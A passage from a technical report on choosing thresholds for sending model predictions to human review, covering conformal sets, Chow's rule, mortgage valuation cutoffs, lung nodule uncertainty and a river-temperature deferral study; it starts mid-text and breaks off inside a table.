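With a classifier, the same procedure gives a set of classes instead of a range, and the size of the set replaces the width. For each held-out case, the developer records one minus the probability the model gave the true class, then takes the same quantile of these values as before. If that quantile is 0.85, the set for a new case contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. Even in this simple version, the size of the set varies from case to case because the probabilities do. The operator can pass cases whose set contains exactly one class and flag the rest, including any with an empty set.

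For the three predictions compared earlier, this rule gives two classes for (0.5, 0.5, 0), three for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and one for the prediction with 90% on a single class. It therefore flags the first two and passes the third, even though the third has higher entropy than the first.

The accuracy of the unflagged answers can differ from the coverage of the sets. Suppose a two-class model has 90% coverage and half of its sets contain both classes. Those sets always contain the correct class, so the 10% of sets that miss it are all in the other half. If each set in that half contains one class, 20% of the unflagged answers are wrong.

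### The variance rule

The width at which a range should be flagged for review depends on the penalty assigned to a review. In *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020) derive the best rule when the loss is the squared error for each case the model keeps and a fixed amount λ for each case it defers.

Suppose cases with features x have a mean outcome f\*(x) and a variance σ²(x). If the model predicts f(x), its expected squared error is

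σ²(x) + (f(x) − f\*(x))²

The best prediction is the mean, which removes the second term and leaves an expected loss of σ²(x). Deferral has a loss of λ, so deferring is better when σ²(x) > λ. Choosing the option with the lower expected loss on every case also minimizes the total expected loss. If a lender would pay as much for an appraisal as to avoid a $20,000 error, λ is 20,000² and the rule defers any house whose price has a standard deviation above $20,000.

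In practice λ is hard to choose, and a given value could send any number of cases to review. Denis and colleagues therefore also solve the problem for a fixed review rate, where the solution is to flag the cases with the highest variance until that rate is reached. The developer needs labeled cases to estimate the mean and the variance, but unlabeled cases are enough to set the threshold. The gap between the actual review rate and the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of unlabeled cases.

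With two classes coded as 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of class 1, so it ranks cases in the same order as entropy.

A real model does not predict the mean perfectly, so the second term of the formula remains, and a threshold should apply to the sum. A house unlike anything in the training data may deserve a flag even if prices for such houses vary little.

Interval width is also only a proxy for variance. Ranking cases by either one gives the same order if all the errors are normally distributed, but the orders can differ when large errors are possible but rare. Suppose a house has a 4% chance of a structural defect that would take $300,000 off its price. That risk alone gives a standard deviation of about $59,000, yet an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile can exclude the loss.

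### A worked example

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 5 in 80% of cases and 15 in the other 20%. They follow bell curves centered on zero, and any error above 10, in either direction, is unacceptable. The model's widths are exactly right, with 95% ranges that are 19.6 wide in the first group and 58.8 wide in the second. The operator flags the wide group. Out of 1,000 cases:

| Group | Cases | Chance of an error above 10 | Unacceptable errors | Acceptable errors |
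|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, flagged | 200 | 50.5% | 101 | 99 |
| Narrow, not flagged | 800 | 4.6% | 36 | 764 |

Error capture is 101 out of 137, or about 74%. About half of the flags are false alarms, even though the widths are correct. With a standard deviation of 15, about half of predictions are off by less than 10, and the reviewer cannot identify them from the width. The 36 missed errors come from the unflagged group, which has a low error rate but is four times as large.

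If the tolerance were 20 instead of 10, the same flags would capture 99.9% of unacceptable errors, but flag precision would fall to 18%. Flag precision can also exceed 50% for numerical predictions, which is impossible on average for a calibrated two-class model. If the standard deviation in the wide group were 30, about 74% of the flags would mark errors above 10.

A 90% split-conformal range for the original mixture would be about ±11.9 in every case. It would contain the true value for 98% of cases in the narrow group but only 57% in the wide group. Overall coverage would still be 90%, so the guarantee holds.

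### Ranges and decisions

The variance rule suits an operator who cares about the size of the error. A lender may care more about whether the house is worth enough to secure the loan. If the lender allows loans of up to 80% of a home's value, a $312,000 loan requires a house worth at least $390,000.

The four houses below illustrate three rules. The first flags ranges wider than $100,000, the second ranges wider than 40% of the estimate, and the third ranges that contain the value the loan requires.

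| House | Estimate | 95% range | Value required | Width in dollars | Width relative to estimate | Range contains value required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $110,000–$190,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | 53%, flag | No |
| B | $400,000 | $370,000–$430,000 | $390,000 | $60,000 | 15% | Yes, flag |
| C | $1,200,000 | $1,050,000–$1,350,000 | $800,000 | $300,000, flag | 25% | No |
| D | $500,000 | $350,000–$650,000 | $480,000 | $300,000, flag | 60%, flag | Yes, flag |

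Each rule flags two houses, and D is the only house flagged by both. House C has a wide range, but even its lower end is far above $800,000, so an appraisal is unlikely to change the decision. House B has the narrowest range, but it needs review because a small error could change the decision.

The decision-crossing rule is Chow's rule applied to a yes-or-no question. A 95% range with equal tails contains the required value when there is more than a 2.5% chance that the estimate and the true value are on opposite sides of the required value. A lender who uses such a wide range will get many false alarms, since most of the flagged decisions would have been right.

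The choice of range affects which loans are flagged. Freddie Mac's *Home Value Explorer* (2022), which describes the company's automated valuation model, includes a sample report on a house in Durham, North Carolina. The estimate is $389,041, with a low value of $339,232, a high value of $446,143 and a forecast standard deviation of 0.14. The low and high values are about one standard deviation from the estimate, so this is roughly a 68% range. If a loan can be at most 80% of the home's value, a $250,000 loan requires a value of $312,500 and a $300,000 loan requires $375,000. Only the second value falls inside the range, so only the $300,000 loan is flagged. A 95% range would start just below $300,000 and flag both loans.

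A crossing rule also needs a decision value set in advance. It treats a possible shortfall of $1,000 the same as one of $100,000, so a lender worried about large losses would still want to know the interval's width.

### Cutoffs in property valuation

Mortgage lenders mostly use relative width, because forecast standard deviation is a proportion of the price. Freddie Mac (2017) let lenders refinance certain mortgages using an estimate from Home Value Explorer if the estimate's forecast standard deviation was no greater than 0.20. The other option was an appraisal with an interior and exterior inspection. Freddie Mac's *Property eligibility and valuation for Enhanced Relief Refinance Mortgages* (2018) kept the cutoff for a later program and required a new appraisal whenever the estimate failed the test. The model returned a value for only about 85% of the properties submitted, so a home might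 also need an appraiser because it had no estimate.

In the 2017 program, fixed-rate loans had no maximum loan-to-value ratio, so a low valuation could not disqualify such a loan for being too large, although it could still affect mortgage insurance. The width rule could therefore require an appraisal for a loan that a crossing rule based on eligibility would not have flagged.

Some home-equity lenders set stricter cutoffs. Newrez's *Closed End Second Standalone Home Equity Loan Underwriting* (2025) allows automated valuations for loans of up to $250,000 if the forecast standard deviation is no more than 0.10 or 0.13, depending on the vendor, and someone inspects the outside of the property. If either condition isn't met, the loan needs an appraisal. Larger loans always need a full appraisal. A 10% error costs far more on an expensive house, which relative width doesn't reflect, but the limit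 on loan size partly makes up for this.

Spring EQ's *Guideline Updates* (2026) replaced separate cutoffs for each vendor, from 0.08 to 0.13, with a single cutoff of 0.15 for loans of up to $400,000. If errors follow a bell curve, each cutoff implies a chance that a valuation exactly at the limit is within 10% of the sale price:

| Cutoff | Where it applied | Chance of being within 10% |
|---|---|---|
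| 0.08 | Spring EQ, one vendor, before the change | 79% |
| 0.10 | Newrez, several vendors | 68% |
| 0.13 | Newrez, two vendors | 56% |
| 0.15 | Spring EQ, all approved vendors, from February 2026 | 50% |
| 0.20 | CMG Home Loans and the Freddie Mac refinance programs | 38% |

With a tolerance of 10%, a cutoff of 0.20 leaves unflagged some valuations that are more likely to be wrong than right. Most unflagged valuations will be more reliable than one at the cutoff.

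A cutoff can also be stated in the wrong units. Newrez's *Closed End Second Update* corrected the cutoff for one vendor from 13 to 0.13. Software that took the 13 literally would have accepted almost every valuation, since even the low-confidence category in Freddie Mac's *Disclosure of HVE Valuation Data through the LPA Feedback Certificate* (2023) runs from 0.201 to 0.400.

Other lenders use a confidence score. theLender's *the2nd Matrix* (2024) requires a full appraisal on certain loans below $400,000 when the model's confidence is under 90%. theLender's *theSecond Matrix* (2026) still has a 90% cutoff for some loans, together with an inspection of the property's condition. The meaning of 90% has depended on the vendor. *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs* (Dohnert, 2025) gives the example of three vendors rating the same property "92," "B" and "High." The new standard bases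 the score on the estimate being within 10% of market value. By that definition, 90% confidence means a forecast standard deviation of about 0.06, which is stricter than any cutoff in the table.

### Measured errors in property valuation

Gadsden Valuations' *Accuracy* (2026) gives results for a British vendor's model on 147,239 sales from the first half of 2026. On standard market sales, 58.8% of valuations were within 10% of the sale price and 84.5% were within 20%. If all the errors came from a single bell curve, the second figure would be nearly 90%. A mixture of easy and hard houses would produce this kind of gap, and interval width could then help flag the hard ones.

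Accuracy varied with price. The model was within 10% on 64% of homes in the £300,000–£500,000 band but on only 38% of those below £150,000, where its median error was an 18.5% overvaluation. Some of that overvaluation may come from the grouping, because if the bands use sale prices, homes that sold for unusually little end up in the lowest band and look overvalued. Any real bias would be a problem for a width flag, because a range can be narrow but centered on the wrong price.

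Gadsden Valuations' *How AVM Confidence Scoring Works* suggests that lenders accept automated valuations with a forecast standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.10 on low-risk loans, get a desktop review or second opinion for those between 0.10 and 0.20, and order a physical valuation for those above 0.20. No valuations fell in the top band, 0.05 or less, in the vendor's test.

Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, studied 26,362 apartment sales in Oslo. Standard conformal intervals were too wide in some parts of the city and too narrow in others. Giving more weight to the model's errors on nearby sales made coverage more even. This weighting also makes interval width depend on location, so a width threshold can pick out areas where the model performs poorly.

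The 68% check against sale prices can miss this unevenness. In *Metrics Matter*, Gordon recommends running the check on a pool of valuations with different forecast standard deviations, and the overall share could be right even if the ranges were too narrow in one district and too wide in another. Gordon also suggests separate tests for high, medium and low confidence, and a lender could likewise test each area separately.

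*Lowering Credit Risk* (Karamon and McManus, 2024) studied how loans performed after Freddie Mac waived the appraisal. The lender submits a value or purchase price, and Freddie Mac uses its models to decide whether to accept it without an appraiser. This seems closer to a crossing rule than to a pure width rule, but some of the criteria are unpublished. Among 5.5 million eligible loans, 0.55% of those with a waiver fell at least 90 days behind on payments, compared with 0.86% of those with an appraisal, excluding delinquencies during pandemic forbearance. After adjustment for differences between the loans and borrowers, the rate was 13.9% lower with a waiver.

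The program may have selected safer loans in ways the adjustment could not capture. When Karamon and McManus used a method meant to correct for this, the estimated advantage fell by 57% and was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Delinquency is also an indirect measure of valuation error, since a borrower can keep paying on an overvalued house, or lose a job and fall behind on one the model valued accurately.

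## How the threshold is chosen

A lender that raises its cutoff from a forecast standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.20 pays for fewer appraisals but accepts worse valuations. Chow's rule, which came from character recognition, settles this kind of trade-off by measuring the costs of errors and reviews on the same scale.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 20, a review costs 1 and the reviewer is always right. If the model's answer has a probability r of being wrong, leaving it alone has an expected cost of 20r. Review is cheaper when 20r is more than 1, so the operator should flag every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. In general, the rule is to flag a case when

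r × cost of an error > cost of a review

This comparison is the same as in the variance rule for numerical predictions, except that the expected cost of an error replaces the variance. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If right answers also have a cost, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) subtracts it from the other two costs before taking the ratio.

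Any cutoff on the chance of error implies a judgment about how much worse an error is than a review. An operator who flags answers with more than a 5% chance of being wrong treats an error as 20 times as bad as a review, even if nobody has discussed how the two compare.

With two classes, the more likely answer has at most a 50% chance of being wrong, so review is not worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error. If it costs less, cases in a middle band of probabilities go to review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a review that costs 0.2 times as much as an error. The model answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8 and "no" when it is below 0.2, and a person decides the cases in between. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96, so the model's probabilities only have to fall on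 the correct side of 0.2 and 0.8.

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) adds that the error rate under this rule can be calculated from how many cases it rejects at each threshold. Suppose 600 cases have a 1% chance of error, 300 have a 5% chance and 100 have a 30% chance. If the operator flags only the last group, the expected number of missed errors is 6 + 15 = 21 out of 900, or 2.3%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the probabilities.

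*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) finds that Chow's single threshold is no longer the best choice when the estimated probabilities contain errors, as they do in practice, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a single threshold assumes the score is equally reliable everywhere, while separate thresholds can allow for differences in reliability between classes or regions. Fitting each extra threshold requires enough data. The alternative is to recalibrate the score until one threshold works for all cases.

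### Unequal costs

Even with perfect probabilities, one threshold on the chance of error is not enough if some errors cost more than others. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, consider a model that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. They assign a cost of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false positive and 1 to a review. A wrong "no" is a missed event and a wrong "yes" is a false positive, so the threshold depends on the model's answer:

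| Model's answer | Cost if wrong | Flag if the chance of error is above | Entropy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 100 | 1/100 = 0.01 | 0.08 bits |
| Yes | 3 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 0.92 bits |

No single entropy cutoff works for both "yes" and "no" answers. A cutoff of 0.08 bits would flag a "yes" with a 2% chance of being wrong, adding a review loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.06. A cutoff of 0.92 bits would pass a "no" with a 30% chance of being wrong, avoiding the review loss of 1 but leaving an expected loss of 30. A cutoff of 0.5 bits would cause both problems. It would pass a "no" with a 10% chance of a missed event, where the expected loss is 10, and flag a "yes" with a 15% chance of being wrong, where the expected loss is 0.45.

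Entropy is the same for a 10% and a 90% chance of a warm day, but at these costs, review is worthwhile only when that chance is between 1% and 66.7%. Without reviewers, the cheapest policy would be to answer "yes" whenever the chance was above 3/103, or 2.9%.

Yu and colleagues also account for reviewers' mistakes by adding their expected cost to the cost of review. Deferral therefore helps only if the reviewer is accurate enough.

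### A lower and an upper cutoff

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) set two cutoffs directly on the probability of a "yes". The system answers "no" below the lower cutoff and "yes" above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between. With two classes, an entropy threshold is the special case in which the two cutoffs are equally far from 0.5.

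A review band centered on 0.5 is best when the goal is accuracy, the probabilities are calibrated and the number of reviews is limited. If the probability of a "yes" is p, a review prevents an error with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and this is largest at 0.5. The best band can move if the goal is F1, which combines the share of "yes" predictions that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds. For a calibrated model without human review, the cutoff between "no" and "yes" that gives the highest F1 is half of that F1. If the highest F1 is 0.8, the cutoff is 0.4, so the most useful reviews may not be those closest to 0.5.

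Muric and Minton choose the two cutoffs by trying many pairs and keeping the ones that give the best result for each number of reviews. In their simulation of 10,000 cases, with most scores near 0 or 1, reviewing 20% of the cases gave an F1 of about 0.93 at most, and further reviews brought diminishing gains. The review rate for a pair depended on how many scores fell between the cutoffs, so the same pair can require reviewing few cases for one model and many for another.

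They also applied the method to their own system for matching records and estimated that F1 would pass 0.985 with fewer than 3% of the pairs under review. They had no correct answers for these pairs, so they calculated F1 from the model's own probabilities, assuming perfect calibration and perfect reviewers.

### When costs are hard to state

The cost of handing a decision to a person can be hard to set. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Costs can also be hard to compare when they come in different units, such as patients harmed and hours of a radiologist's time. Many operators therefore fix another quantity, for example the number of reviews or the error rate among unflagged cases.

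In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove that the same kind of rule is optimal for three goals: minimizing total cost, maximizing coverage at a target error rate, and minimizing the error rate at a fixed coverage. The rule ranks cases by expected loss, which is the sum of each possible error's probability times its cost, and flags every case above a single cutoff. Only the cutoff's value depends on the goal.

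The right cutoff can differ from the target error rate. Suppose cases are spread evenly between a 0 and 10% chance of error, and the operator wants an error rate of 2% among unflagged cases. The cutoff should be 4%, because cases between 0 and 4% have an average error rate of 2%. Coverage is then 40%. An operator who mistakenly set the cutoff at 2% would get an error rate of 1% but only 20% coverage.

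If many cases are tied at the cutoff, Franc and colleagues flag a random share of them to meet the target. Ties would be common with semantic entropy from five samples, which has only seven possible values.

| What the operator sets | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|
| Costs of errors and reviews | Review rate |
| Lower and upper probability | Review rate |
| Number of reviews | Error rate among unflagged cases |
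| Percentile of past scores | Error rate, and the review rate if the cases change |
| Target error rate | Review rate, and error rates within subgroups |
| Penalty for deferring, used in training | Review rate and error rate, until someone measures them |

### A fixed number of reviews

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes settings where the cost of a review is unclear but reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases. The operator then flags the k most uncertain cases in each batch.

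Yu and colleagues show that when errors have unequal costs, the operator should rank cases by the expected saving from review. With their costs, reviewing a "no" that has a 3% chance of being wrong saves an expected 3 − 1 = 2, where 1 is the cost of the review. Reviewing a "yes" that has a 40% chance of being wrong saves only 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Ranking by entropy would reverse the order, because the "no" has an entropy of 0.19 bits and the "yes" has 0.97. The operator should also stop sending cases for review when the expected saving reaches zero, even if the reviewers have time left.

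A fixed review budget keeps the workload steady even when the number of errors changes. Suppose a clinic reviews 20 of its 100 scans a day. If the model usually makes five errors a day and the score ranks them well, the reviewers may see nearly all of them. If a faulty scanner causes 40 errors one day, at least 20 will go unreviewed, and the number of flags will still be 20.

Picking the top k also requires the whole batch. When cases arrive one at a time, the operator has to set a cutoff in advance that will produce about the right number of flags. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) points out that nobody can know the ideal cutoff exactly, because that would require knowing the true risk of every case and how those risks are distributed. The operator estimates it from past scores and may adjust it as the reviewers' workload changes.

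### A percentile of past scores: lung nodules

Peeters, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation*, set a cutoff this way in one group of patients and applied it to another. Their model uses 20 neural networks to estimate the chance that a nodule, a small spot on a chest CT scan, is cancerous. The uncertainty score is the average of the networks' entropies.

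The first group had 883 nodules, 65 of them malignant, from a Danish lung cancer screening trial. The 90th percentile of the scores was 0.51 bits and the 95th was 0.59, so these cutoffs flagged about 10% and 5% of the nodules. The second group had 374 nodules, 207 of them malignant, from a Dutch academic hospital where patients had CT scans for all kinds of medical reasons. The same cutoffs flagged 27% and 15% of these nodules. A hospital that had planned its staffing around the Danish figures would have had almost three times as many reviews as expected.

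Part of the reason is that the hospital's nodules were larger and its scans less uniform. The model's uncertainty varied greatly by nodule type. In the Danish data, the 90th-percentile cutoff flagged 1.9% of small solid nodules but 62.5% of large part-solid ones.

The cutoffs separated cases the model handled well from cases it handled badly. AUC here is the chance that a malignant nodule gets a higher malignancy score than a benign one.

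| Cutoff | Group | Flagged | AUC, unflagged | AUC, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | Danish screening | 10% | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 0.51 | Dutch hospital | 27% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0.59 | Danish screening | 5% | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 0.59 | Dutch hospital | 15% | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The model was not much better than guessing on flagged nodules. But removing them did little to improve the AUC, which was already 0.93 for all nodules in the Danish data and 0.88 in the Dutch data, and neither change was statistically significant. Peeters and colleagues also measured the share of malignant nodules the model found when it was set to clear 95% of the benign ones. With the 0.51 cutoff, this share was 68% for all the Danish nodules and a little over 80% for the unflagged ones. In the Dutch data, it was 32% for all nodules and 34% for the unflagged ones.

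In the screening group, unlike in the Dutch mammography data, flagged nodules were more likely to be malignant than unflagged ones. Of the 89 flagged nodules, 25 were malignant (28%), compared with 40 of the 794 unflagged ones (5%). In the hospital group, flagged nodules were less likely to be malignant than unflagged ones (48% compared with 58%). A reviewer who had learned from the screening group to treat a flag as a sign of cancer would have been misled in the hospital group.

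Peeters and colleagues call the percentiles arbitrary. They chose them to keep most cases with the model, and they recommend that each clinical setting discuss its own threshold. A useful place to start is how the cutoff weighs errors against reviews. If all 20 networks agreed, a score of 0.51 would mean a malignancy probability of about 11% or 89%. For a calibrated model, Chow's rule gives that cutoff when any error is about nine times as bad as a review. Few clinicians would consider a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan equally bad.

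The average of the 20 entropies also does not measure disagreement between the networks, so neither cutoff would flag a nodule that half the networks rated almost certainly malignant and half rated almost certainly benign.

The Dutch hospital could have brought its review rate back to 10% by setting the threshold at the 90th percentile of its own scores. But nodules with scores that counted as too uncertain in the screening trial would then have gone without human review. A percentile determines how many of the cases used to set it are flagged, but not how many of the model's predictions on the unflagged cases are wrong.

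### A guaranteed error rate

To control the error rate among unflagged cases, the operator needs held-out cases with known answers. The simplest approach is to choose the threshold that flags the fewest of these cases while keeping the error rate among the rest within the target. But the error rate on a limited number of cases may be low by chance, and trying many thresholds makes it more likely that the operator will choose one for which this is true.

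The method of Geifman and El-Yaniv accounts for both problems. It sorts the held-out cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It then counts the errors among the unflagged cases and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. A 95% bound is the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that few errors or fewer. If the bound is below the target, the method tries a looser threshold; otherwise, it tries a stricter one. With 5,000 held-out cases, the search takes 13 steps, and the method divides the permitted chance of failure equally among them.

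The bound requires a lot of data when the target is strict. For one threshold chosen in advance, an operator who wants 95% confidence in an error rate below 1% needs 299 unflagged cases with no errors. With 10 errors in 1,000 unflagged cases, the observed rate is 1% but the bound is about 1.7%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on photographs, using the network's top probability as the score and allowing a 0.1% chance of failure. These are some of the results on separate test images:

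| Images | Target error rate | Measured error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 5% | 4.9% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 2% | 1.9% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 5% | 4.1% | 45% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 5% | 4.7% | 49% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 10% | 9.9% | 65% |

The method met every target, but the operator could not choose the coverage. On ImageNet, cutting the error rate from 10% to 2% raised the share of images needing review from 35% to 74%. Newer networks make fewer errors and would leave fewer images for review at the same targets.

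The guarantee holds for any score, but with a poor score, more cases must go to human review to reach the same error rate. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% when the score was the top probability and more than 20% when it was based on dropout. The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same population as the held-out ones, so a threshold certified on the Danish screening nodules would have had no guarantee in the Dutch hospital.

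### Guarantees on average

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of loss. The method adds the largest loss that one more case could have to the total loss on n held-out cases, then chooses the least cautious setting at which this sum, divided by n + 1, is no more than the target. For example, if the operator wants missed errors to make up at most 2% of all cases and has 1,000 held-out cases, the threshold may leave at most 19 missed errors among them, because (19 + 1)/1,001 is just under 2%.

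This guarantee is weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's because it holds only on average over many sets of held-out cases. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues marked polyps in images of the gut and aimed to miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it probably exceeded 10% in a large share of the splits.

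The method also requires a loss that never rises as the operator flags more cases. Missed errors as a share of all cases meet this condition, since flagging another case cannot create a missed error. The error rate among unflagged cases, however, can rise. If 2 of 100 unflagged answers are wrong and the operator then flags 10 of the correct ones, the rate goes up from 2% to 2.2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise in this way, the guarantee can fail by almost any amount.

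The distinction matters when coverage is low. If missed errors make up 2% of all cases and the model decides only 40% of cases, 5% of its unflagged answers are wrong.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) provides a guarantee for the error rate among unflagged cases that depends on how stable the threshold is. Stability is measured by how many places the threshold moves in the ranking of held-out cases when one of them is left out. With a target of 5%, 999 held-out cases and an average largest move of two places, errors beyond the target amount to at most 0.38% of all cases. The threshold is stable if the score ranks errors well, but a single case can move it a long way if the error rate stays close to the target over a long stretch of the ranking.

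Related methods apply to other kinds of prediction. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) sets thresholds for answers from language models, with a guarantee that becomes exact only as the number of held-out cases grows. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) covers losses such as squared error, so it suits numerical predictions.

A guarantee on the overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. If 90% of the unflagged cases come from a group with a 1% error rate and 10% from a group with an 11% error rate, the overall rate is 2%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that a single threshold cannot detect or correct this. Calibrating each group separately would do both, but it needs enough held-out cases from the small group. *Cost-Sensitive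 Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) calibrates each class separately, then derives break-even points for deferral from the price of a review and the reviewers' error rate.

### A learned rule

An operator can also train a second model to decide which cases to defer. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) had 50 networks each diagnose every patient. They fed the 50 probabilities and two entropy scores into another network, which output either a diagnosis or a decision to defer. A training weight controlled how strongly to discourage deferral.

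That weight controls the workload only indirectly. In a test on diagnosing heart attacks from hospital discharge summaries, lowering it from 1.31 to 1.23 raised the review rate from 38% to 56%. An earlier kind of learned rule, without the entropy inputs, gave even less control, because its review rate went up and down as the weight fell steadily.

Liu and colleagues compared their learned deferral rule with a plain threshold on the entropy of the 50 networks' votes. On the discharge summaries, the learned rule deferred 49% of patients to reach an F1 of 0.90 on the rest, and the threshold deferred 51%. In detecting chronic illnesses from health records, the vote entropy was zero for 86% of patients, so the threshold could defer at most the other 14%, and F1 got no higher than 0.73. The learned rule reached 0.82 by deferring 49%. On chest X-rays, the networks voted unanimously on every image,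 so the threshold could not be used.

This is evidence about counting votes more than about entropy. A network that gives a 51% chance of disease casts the same vote as one that gives 99%. The networks' probabilities differed on the X-rays, so the predictive entropy of their average would still have ranked the images. Liu and colleagues also tried a score based on the probabilities, which didn't help. But its formula leaves out the probability of a negative diagnosis, so it isn't predictive entropy either.

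### The Columbia River study

In a September 2026 study, Yu and colleagues compare several of these rules on one task, with the same model and costs. The model predicts whether the Columbia River at The Dalles, Oregon, will be warmer than 18°C, a level that can harm salmon. Its inputs are daily weather from Portland's airport and river measurements such as flow, but not water temperature or the date. The data cover August to November of each year from 1996 to 2024. The researchers trained the model on 1,086 days before 2011, used 488 days from 2011 to 2014 for calibration, and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onward. It was right on 92.7% of the test days.

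They then trained an error estimator, a small model that predicts the chance that the main model is wrong. Its inputs are the main model's confidence and entropy, the spread of its ensemble, a measure of conflict between weather-based and river-based predictions, two conformal measures, and the distance from the training data. The estimator ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. Yet deferring by the estimator was more expensive than applying Chow's rule to the model's confidence. Costs are in units of one review, with a simulated reviewer who is always right:

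| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0% | 2.63 |
| Model alone, cutoff for "yes" adjusted to the costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Chow's rule on the model's confidence | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| Learned error estimator | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Reviewing every day | 100% | 1.000 |

Most of the extra cost came from reviews. Errors alone cost 0.127 a day with the estimator and 0.106 with Chow's rule, so the additional reviews did not reduce the cost of errors.

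This is probably because AUROC measures the whole ranking, while the cost depends heavily on one point in it. A "no" needs review if its chance of being wrong is above 1%. The estimator was trained on 1,195 days, about 98 of them errors, which is very little data for telling a 0.5% risk from a 1.5% risk. If an estimator gives every safe day 1.5% instead of 0.5%, all of those days go to review, although the ranking barely changes.

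In the table, adjusting the cutoff for "yes" lowered the cost from 2.63 to 0.596 without any reviews. The learned estimator, with reviews on 44% of days, lowered it by only another 0.029.

Other rules did worse. Two learned deferral rules cost 1.048 and 1.310 a day, and an earlier hand-built rule cost 1.244, all more than reviewing everything. The hand-built rule had the highest error capture, at 93.2%, but it flagged 74.8% of days, and error capture gives the same weight to a false positive as to a missed event, which costs more.

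The best policy varied with the costs and the budget. When a missed event cost only 5, using the estimator to choose cases for review had a slightly higher cost than using the model alone (0.275 against 0.268). When Yu and colleagues fixed the review rate, Chow's rule was best at 15–20%, but other scores were better at lower and higher rates.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 12 other models. The error estimator had a lower loss than Chow's rule on six of them, as did a simpler method that only recalibrated the model's confidence, separately for "yes" and "no". The average difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimator helped most on a model that had deliberately been made overconfident, where it reduced the loss from 1.478 to 0.566. Its main benefit therefore seems to be correcting bad probabilities, which an operator can do without the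 additional inputs.

The costs are illustrative, and no real reviewers took part. The task is fairly easy, since a model given only the month was right on 94.1% of days.

### Ten other rivers

Yu and colleagues also applied the Columbia model to ten other river stations without retraining it, and its error rate ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%. Their support check, designed for this situation, measures how far a day's inputs are from the training data. When that distance exceeds the 95th percentile of the training distances, the check raises the estimated chance of error to at least 50%. The expected loss from accepting the answer without review is then at least 50 for a "no" and at least 1.5 for a "yes", so both go to review.

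The support check flagged every day at every station, so every day went to review, at a cost of 1 per day. With a perfect reviewer, this policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations. A learned deferral rule cost less at the other two, on the Clearwater and Snake rivers. Chow's rule, which relies on the model's confidence, sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of days for review and never had the lowest cost.

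Detecting that a river is unfamiliar does not help decide which days to review there. Yu and colleagues allowed reviews on exactly half the days, by a reviewer who was right 95% of the time. The average daily cost was 1.773 with the error estimator and the support check, 1.778 with Chow's rule, and 1.865 with no review. They conclude that a system that needs review every day should be calibrated on local data before anyone relies on it for long.

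## How often a flag is right

A reviewer working through a queue of flagged cases wants to know how many of them contain an error, which depends on flag precision. The organization that relies on the model's answers cares more about error capture. Both start from the number of correct flags, divided by all flags for precision and by all errors for capture, so they are linked:

flag precision = error rate × error capture ÷ review rate

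*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) applies this identity to a detector that flags wrong labels in training data. The share of labels the detector flags matches the share that are wrong only when precision equals capture. In most review systems, precision is much lower than capture, so the number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of errors.

The table compares two models over 10,000 predictions each. The first is the model from the earlier example, which gets 5% of cases wrong, and the second gets 1% wrong. For both, the threshold flags 20% of cases and captures 60% of the errors.

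| | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 500 | 100 |
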